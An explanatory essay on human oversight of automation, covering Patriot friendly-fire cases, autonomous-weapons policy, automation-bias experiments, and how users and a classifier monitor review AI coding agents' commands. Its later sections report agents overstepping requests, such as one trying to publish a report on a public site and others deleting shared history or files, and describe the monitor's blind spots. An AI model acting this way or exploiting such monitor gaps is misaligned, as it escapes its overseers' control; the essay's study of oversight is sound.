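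In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. The descent also matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. These criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was coming straight at them, so they fired, killing both men on the Tornado.

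According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command's investigators concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry criticised Patriot training, which taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

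The crew also had little chance of learning from another source that the classification was wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The launch needed human approval (level 5), but nearly all the crew's evidence came from the machine whose classification they were supposed to check. As in the login example, a second check adds little protection when it is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

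On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, recounts that the battery had kept its launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false track appeared, the crew received an order to make the launchers ready, but no order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode and launched as soon as the launchers were ready. Taking them off standby had removed the human veto, although the crew had not intended to approve a launch.

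### What the official review concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot was a substantial success as a missile defence. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or casualties. The board found the same broad faults behind the friendly fire: IFF performed very poorly, air defence systems shared too little information, and the way Patriot operated did not suit the conditions well.

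The board wrote that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were trained to trust the software. It considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, nine missiles shared the airspace with some 41,000 coalition sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000, but that still meant two aircraft shot down for the nine missiles it engaged.

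Under the threshold formula for alarms, the right setting depends heavily on these conditions. If missiles and friendly aircraft are equally common, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the system should fire whenever a missile is more likely than an aircraft to produce the radar reading. At the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles in Iraq, a missile would have to be more than 4,000 times as likely to produce it. A setting that protects a base under mass attack can therefore be far too aggressive where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber missiles.

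The board recommended more oversight and control by operators, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the IFF, improving the links between air defence systems, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. This second group would probably have mattered more for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already had the authority to hold fire but lacked a reason to use it. More operator control would have been more useful in the F/A-18 case.

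Later analysts have also disagreed about which causes to emphasise. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Army psychologist John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, criticised the crews' uncritical trust in automation. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns as evidence that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. These explanations are compatible, since the Army chose both the software and the training that taught crews to trust it.

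### An experiment on identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use a machine's advice in a similar task. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a suggestion from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and both groups could then change their answers.

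Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without enough checking. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's reliance on the AI also depended on how difficult the task was and how the system was described.

This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make operators worse at judging its advice. The experiment does not prove it, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what participants already knew and did not assign some of them to training. Other differences between the groups may explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public who faced no danger, whereas a Patriot crew knows its equipment far better but has to decide while a missile may be on its way.

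### The case for delegating engagement

The best argument for letting a weapon fire without approval is that a person sometimes cannot decide in time. Suppose 20 missiles will reach a ship within a minute, and an officer needs ten seconds to judge each one. The officer can judge only six, so requiring approval leaves the ship undefended against the other 14. An attacker who knows this can overwhelm the defence by firing more missiles at once, which is called a saturation attack. An attacker may also jam the radio link to a remotely operated weapon, which then has to act alone or not at all.

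Supporters also argue that machines could behave more consistently than frightened or exhausted soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, points out that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching person is armed may shoot in self-defence, while a robot could wait and risk being destroyed. Arkin also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing. Arkin argues that people under stress tend to fit new information to the attack they expect, which a machine need not do.

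The Vincennes disaster is more ambiguous evidence than this suggests, because *Machine Failing* includes it among its cases of flawed military software. A machine that read the altitude correctly might still have misclassified the aircraft for another reason, as Patriot did with the Tornado. Consistency is an advantage only if the rule is good, because every machine that uses a bad rule will repeat the error.

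### The case against it

Misidentification is more serious in war than in most other settings because the enemy tries to cause it. Soldiers can disguise vehicles, send false signals or hide among civilians. The law of war also requires judgements that depend on context. A person with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding livestock, or a soldier about to surrender, whom it is illegal to attack. Before an attack, a commander must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Better sensors help counter deception but do not provide the judgement the law requires.

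The objection from dignity would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over human beings. On this view, a decision to kill must come from someone who can understand what it means to take a life and could choose mercy. A common reply is that an artillery shell does not understand its victim either, but a person chooses where to fire a shell, whereas an autonomous weapon may select someone whom no human has considered. The objection hardly applies to a system that shoots down unmanned missiles, so it supports a ban on targeting people more clearly than a ban on all automatic fire.

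The third danger is escalation. If two countries' systems respond to each other in seconds, an accidental shot may lead to a battle before either government knows about it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, 2020) reports some support for this from a RAND Corporation war game, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One war game cannot show how likely this is in reality, but both systems may follow their rules correctly and still help to start a war that neither side wants.

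A fast response therefore helps the side being attacked but is dangerous when there is no attack. Automatic fire is easiest to justify for a ship or base facing incoming missiles in an area with few friendly or civilian aircraft. It is hardest to justify for weapons that search for people over a wide area, where humans have more time to decide and the machine's task is harder. Patriot in 2003 was between these cases because it was supposed to target missiles, but thousands of crewed aircraft were flying nearby.

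### What "meaningful human control" requires

The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The phrase was meant to exclude cases in which a person is present but has no real influence, such as someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) proposes that people must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also proposes that the weapon must have a suitable, tested design and that its operators must be properly trained.

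The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado consciously decided to fire, but they did not know enough about the airspace, and their training had not prepared them for false alarms. They arguably lacked meaningful control even though they were in the loop, so meaningful control requires more than including a person in the procedure.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a broader account with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each shot, although the second is meant to prevent cases where no one is responsible.

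Critics object that "meaningful" leaves the hardest questions open. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof attributes much of the phrase's popularity to its imprecision, which lets governments endorse it without agreeing on what it prohibits. One disagreement is about when people must exercise control. In the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, edited by Williams and Scharre, Mark Roorda argues that the alliance's targeting process already includes the necessary human decisions before any weapon is deployed. On that view, a commander could have meaningful control over a weapon that spends an hour looking for tanks in an area the commander has approved. Someone who thinks control must cover each attack would disagree, because a school bus might enter the area during that hour.

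A strict definition could also rule out weapons that armies already use. A crew firing artillery at coordinates cannot see the target either, and depends on information that may be out of date. Supporters of the definition could call for tighter rules on artillery too, but few governments would agree.

More specific limits would avoid some of the vagueness. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed requiring human supervision and restricting the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them. An inspector could much more easily check whether a weapon switches itself off after an hour than whether someone's control over it was meaningful.

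### US policy and the UN's decision to draft rules

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can consist of deciding when, where and how to use a weapon that then selects its own targets, so a person does not have to approve every engagement.

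The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Human-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The exemption applies where the case for speed is strongest. But it depends mainly on the type of attack, and the Patriot shootdowns show that the amount of friendly traffic nearby also matters.

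Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. At their November 2026 conference in Geneva, they were due to discuss what could form the basis of a future agreement (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*). On 21 November they agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, November 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*).

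According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference did not commit to a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, a deadline that will now be missed.

Even a nonbinding text could influence how armed forces buy and test weapons, particularly if it sets limits that outsiders can check. The need for consensus makes vague wording more likely, because each government can interpret vague rules to permit the weapons it already has. While the experts continue their work, existing international law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically requires a person to approve an attack.

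## Why people who monitor or approve machine decisions miss errors

Requiring a person to approve or supervise a machine's actions protects people only if that person notices when the machine is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no evidence except what the machine gave them. But people also miss errors when they can see the evidence, and they tend to miss more when the machine is usually right.

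Suppose a clerk has to check the decisions of a system that makes one mistake in every 1,000. If each check takes 30 seconds, the clerk works for more than eight hours for each mistake. In the other 999 cases, the result would have been the same without the check. The clerk also has other work with more visible results, so to make time for it, the clerk begins to check faster and then looks only at cases that seem odd. Many of the system's mistakes look much like its correct decisions, so the clerk approves them too. Unless the damage comes to light, the clerk remembers each missed mistake as a correct decision and trusts the system a little more.

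Psychologists call this reduced checking complacency, though some of the reduction makes sense. Eight hours of checking is worthwhile to prevent a loss of 10,000 euros, but not a loss of 10. The problem arises when the clerk gets into the habit of checking less on ordinary cases and then does the same with the rare case that could do serious harm.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem for industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, but they still rely on those operators to check that the automation works and to do whatever the designers could not automate. The remaining tasks are the hardest ones, and the operators no longer do the easy tasks that kept them in practice.

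Watching a machine is hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants have tried to keep operators attentive by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

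A company usually installs a computer to make decisions because it decides faster than a person, weighs more factors and applies more precise criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a poor standard for checking the computer. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, but a person can check some decisions, when the answer is easier to verify than to work out and there is time to verify it. For example, a watchman who could never compare forty smoke sensors in his head can still walk to aisle 6 and see whether it is on fire.

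An operator who notices an error may have to take over, which requires both an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing and skills that fade without use. Bainbridge reports that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who takes over from a failing machine doesn't have that time. The machine may also have hidden the fault. If a tank leaks, an automatic controller can keep the level steady by pumping in more liquid, and the gauge looks normal until the pump reaches its limit.

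Bainbridge was mainly concerned with people who watch a process in which little happens. The half-hour limit does not apply directly to someone who approves a machine's actions one by one, because that person has plenty to do. The observation about logs still applies, because people can press "approve" without thinking about what they are approving, just as they can copy a number without thinking about what it means.

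### Attention and wrong advice

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency in people who monitor machines and automation bias in people who take advice from them. They argued that the two overlap and depend largely on how people distribute their attention. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete with the monitoring. They found both effects in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not remove complacency, instructions do not prevent automation bias, and teams are prone to that bias as well as individuals. A company therefore can't count on its most experienced people or a second reviewer to solve the problem.

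Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied what people do when a machine's advice is wrong. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, an automated aid named the fault, and participants could verify the diagnosis by clicking on two to four readings. They also had other work, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

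In two earlier studies by Manzey's group with a task of this kind, the aid at some point gave a wrong diagnosis, which 21% of participants followed in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not fully checked the aid's diagnoses, and people who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip checks. Only a minority of the participants who had looked at all the necessary readings made the error.

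Some people in that minority see that the readings contradict the aid but believe the aid anyway. Others look at the readings without registering what they show. Requiring reviewers to open the evidence would reduce skipped checks but do little about either of these errors. For the same reason, a log showing that a reviewer opened a file does not prove that the reviewer understood it.

The participants in the 2012 experiments were not trained operators, and they risked nothing by being wrong. But the evidence they needed to catch the error was only a few clicks away. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable service did, which is one argument for letting people experience failures in training.

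### Do people cope worse when the machine does more?

Bainbridge's argument implies that the more of the work a machine has been doing, the worse people will handle a failure. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

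More automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to +1) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People with more automation also tended to report less workload and to know less about the state of the system, although individual experiments varied widely on both points.

The trade-off was stronger in six experiments comparing machines that only analysed the situation with machines that also selected the action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. One plausible reason is that people who choose the action themselves have to understand the situation first. An operator who only confirms a choice can skip that step without noticing a problem until the machine fails.

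The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. One was the life-support experiment of 2012, which compared three aids. The first gave a diagnosis, the second also listed the necessary actions, and the third also carried them out once the participant confirmed. Participants had trouble returning to manual control only after working with the third aid. This suggests that losing practice in carrying out actions may matter as much as losing practice in choosing them. Automation bias did not depend on which aid participants used, so limiting a machine to diagnosis does not remove the danger that people will follow a wrong diagnosis.

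Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, criticize the evidence for the lumberjack effect in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and that those four provide little evidence for the predicted pattern. They accept that the results may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they don't accept that engineers should apply them to a power station.

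In their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four studies from realistic nuclear simulators. In one from 2009, automation took the plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when a crew had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. In another study, they tried to grade how automated six realistic scenarios were and found they could justify almost any grade, depending on what they counted.

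*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) describes the researchers' most direct test of the lumberjack effect, in which licensed crews carried out procedures with different degrees of computer support. Contrary to the lumberjack effect, the crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews dealt with failures.

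Wickens and colleagues replied that this experiment did not properly test the effect. A valve in the plant failed while the computer support kept working, and a working aid would be expected to help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The awareness test asked operators which readings were important, which they may know from their training, rather than what the readings currently were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

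The reply weakens the experiment as evidence against the effect but adds no evidence that the effect occurs among professionals. Wickens and colleagues themselves call that question open. A nuclear crew knows its plant, and its members can correct one another. A person who approves an AI agent's commands alone usually has less support, so the laboratory results may apply better to that job than to a control room.

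### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Many software developers now approve a machine's actions as part of their everyday work, because they use AI coding agents. These agents use a language model to edit files and run commands on the developer's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before running most commands, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default, in which a classifier, itself a language model, reviews commands in the user's place.

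Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind this change. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier.

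The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. The testers and the classifier therefore agreed on stopping 137 commands and allowing 110.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
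| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

A company that blocked every command rejected by either the classifier or the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than with the classifier alone. The commands that the classifier missed were mostly hard for people too. The testers caught only six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if they had been equally likely to spot every command.

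The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The attentional account predicts this decline in the testers, but Anthropic did not report whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. People who approve quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful readers, which would exaggerate the decline.

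Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. In the same announcement, it advertised that auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption. It also chose the dangerous commands, and a classifier may do unusually well on the kinds of danger its maker had in mind. Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for either side, even though anyone can catch every dangerous command by rejecting everything.

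The artificial setting could have led the testers to catch either fewer or more dangerous commands than developers at work would. They had no files of their own to lose, and they didn't know the project well enough to tell easily when a command was out of place. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a developer with a deadline may be more rushed than a paid tester. The ranking would reverse only if developers at work caught more than six times the share of dangerous commands that the testers did. That seems unlikely for the average user under these conditions, but it is possible for a careful one.

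People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, another relied on automated review, and a third wrote general rules in advance. Based on the published counts, people who reviewed each action blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones, automated review blocked about 54%, and the rules blocked about 40%. The difference between the first two is small enough to be due to chance.

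Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, more than a third of the actions were wrong, and the prompts described the actions in plain language. Anthropic's testers had to find a single dangerous command in a long run of harmless ones. The tasks and automated reviewers also differed, so the experiments do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that people can judge individual actions reasonably well when errors are common and prompts are few, but real use of a good agent is more like Anthropic's experiment.

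### What happens in real use

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Other evidence makes reflexive approval more likely. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

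Smaller studies report similar findings. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval can reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. A program that treats repeated approval as evidence of what the user wants and stops asking may keep taking actions the user approved only because they were tired.

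Reading more carefully would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information (some reports involved both problems). For instance, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but does not show what the script does, so a user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains without seeing it.

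Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the account owners had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other level of severity that Anthropic tested.

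This comparison involves real work and real damage, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may never have been shown to a person, because the user had already created a rule allowing them. A model did the grading and could have made different mistakes when grading each kind of session.

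The flagged sessions were not a random sample either, and the percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. The published percentages would then mean 63 sessions with serious harm under manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so serious harm would have been slightly more common in auto mode. Nothing suggests this happened, but a fair comparison would require the rate among all sessions, or users assigned to a mode at random.

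### When the classifier hands a decision back

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews an agent's actions. Many actions skip this review. The agent can read files automatically, and it can edit files inside the project folder because users can undo those edits. For the remaining actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decision, and an attacker cannot easily reach the classifier with instructions hidden in a web page.

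The classifier first checks each command with a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags a command, the classifier reasons about it at greater length before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, this extra step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user.

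The version in that test missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent going too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up some proposed code changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The user has an advantage over the classifier here because they know what they meant by the request. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

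Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no person is present, the program ends the task. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* adds that users can set rules that make the program always ask about certain actions. If the review system returns no verdict, the program does not carry out the action. The classifier is supposed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending a company's code or passwords outside, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

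Handing control back to a person after repeated blocks helps them find problems, because a blocked action is far more likely to be dangerous than a typical one. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 83% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. About one blocked action in six would then be dangerous. The interruption is also a sign that something unusual is going on.

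But the user also faces Bainbridge's takeover problem. The agent may have been working alone for an hour, and the user has to understand what it has done before judging the next action it proposes. Once manual approval is back on, prompts for routine commands also return, and a user who switched to auto mode to escape them may well approve them without reading them.

### Approving every action and reviewing plans

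Requiring a person to approve every action gives weak protection in long sessions with a reliable agent. It is still useful when a single action can have large consequences, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Asking less often does not automatically make people more careful. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with each prompt, and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter. The amount of fatigue was assumed, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, since even a well-rested reviewer can't reject an action that the system never shows.

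Experienced users seem to shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than others, but also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the robotics company Nuro describes running three or four sessions at once and checking on them when necessary. But when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. He is a satisfied customer whom Anthropic chose to quote, but he sensibly focuses his attention where a mistake would affect other people.

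Users can also review the plan before the agent starts. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes up once and explains the work in sentences, while a permission prompt often shows a single line of code, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative format for the reviewer. Reviewing a plan also draws on the user's knowledge of what they want, which is better than any classifier's.

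The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones. In Claude Code, the alternative to accepting a plan is to keep planning and tell the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably ordinary requests for a different design. Anthropic planted dangerous single commands to see how many users would notice them, but it did not do the same with plans. People could also start approving long plans without reading them if the plans are usually fine.

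Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the plan contains, and agents improvise when a step fails. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked the attempt. A user reviewing the plan to upload the report would have had no reason to object, because the dangerous step appeared only after the work had begun. Reviewing plans can replace many routine approvals, but something still has to check the agent's actions as they happen.

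## What people need to know and be able to do

Supervising a machine takes interaction competence as well as attention. A developer who reads every prompt can still approve a script without understanding it, and a pilot who notices a fault at once may not know which switch stops it. Trainers can test this competence more easily if they divide it into five abilities. The table gives a test of each ability for an analyst who oversees software that suspends accounts.

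| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Doing the task unaided | The analyst judges 200 old logins without seeing the software's verdicts, and the examiner compares the error rates with last year's |
| Knowing the machine's limits and cost settings | The analyst predicts which of 20 unusual logins the software will misjudge, and works out how bad a missed theft must be, relative to a wrongful suspension, for the threshold to be right |
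| Reading the machine's current state | The examiner blanks the screen without warning and asks which accounts the software has suspended and what it will do next if nobody responds |
| Judging when to rely on it | The analyst accepts or rejects a mixture of right and wrong verdicts, and the examiner counts both kinds of mistake |
| Taking over in time | The software fails without warning, and the clock runs until the analyst has completed the right action |

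These tests are easy to design badly. If one login in 1,000 is a thief's, a random sample of 200 will contain no thieves' logins about four times in five, so the examiner has to add some. But people probably look harder when threats are common, so the analyst will do better in the test than at work.

Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another. The Lion Air pilots could fly a 737 by hand, but nobody had told them that MCAS existed. Employers probably teach least about the settings that determine how heavily the software counts each kind of mistake. An analyst may know that the software catches 95% of thieves but not that it applies the same threshold to an intensive-care nurse and a canteen clerk, and so have no reason to check the nurse's suspension first.

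### Four conditions for effective oversight

A competent person may still be unable to change anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, therefore start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can do something that really changes the system or its effects.
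- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can choose that action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

The three people who cancelled the gun alert in Baltimore County knew that it was false and wanted to stop the response, but they lacked causal power, so their cancellation did not stop the police. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire but lacked the knowledge that would have led them to do so. Sterz and colleagues illustrate a loss of self-control with someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind wanders. Their example of conflicting intentions is a recruiter who has to correct unfair hiring software but is also supposed to invite only the best-rated candidates.

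Sterz and colleagues say that competence makes a person more likely to acquire the necessary knowledge, keep control of themselves and use their power well, but they do not count it as one of the conditions. They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. On this view, a company cannot hold a supervisor morally responsible for failing to stop a machine if the supervisor had no working stop button.

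One difficulty is that people can cause their own ignorance. An operator who never opened the manual does not know what to do when the machine fails, and so seems to escape responsibility. The natural reply is that the operator was responsible earlier, when there was still time to read it.

Sterz and colleagues derived the conditions from existing research and did not test them. They also deliberately do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why an arrangement fails than for certifying that one works. The conditions can also conflict in practice. If a supervisor has to write a report after every override, feeling answerable may encourage careful checking, but it may also discourage overriding a machine that is wrong.

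### What training achieves

Telling people that a machine can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated life-support system like the one in Manzey's later experiments, with an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All the students were warned that the aid might fail. For half of them, it also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

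In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had learned about as much from one real failure as the second had from training. Outside a laboratory, the first real failure may cause the accident that the training was meant to prevent.

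The training did not help with a different kind of failure, a wrong diagnosis from the aid. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, about three quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

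People therefore seem to learn to distrust a particular function rather than the whole machine. Staff who work with containment software would need to practise with an attack it misses, an innocent account it suspends, and perhaps a case where it correctly detects an intruder but disconnects the wrong computer. The experiment was small, and the test came straight after the training, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts. A sizeable minority also missed the fault despite the training, which fits the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias.

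Airline pilots especially need practice with TCAS because most go years between resolution advisories. EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA surveyed about 3,800 pilots on the five years ending in 2017. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, training covered demanding types such as crossing climbs and descents only around 30% of the time. Crossing climbs were also the advisories that pilots in simulators were reluctant to leave to the autopilot. Of the pilots involved in an advisory that a crew did not follow, about 5% had received no TCAS training in the previous five years.

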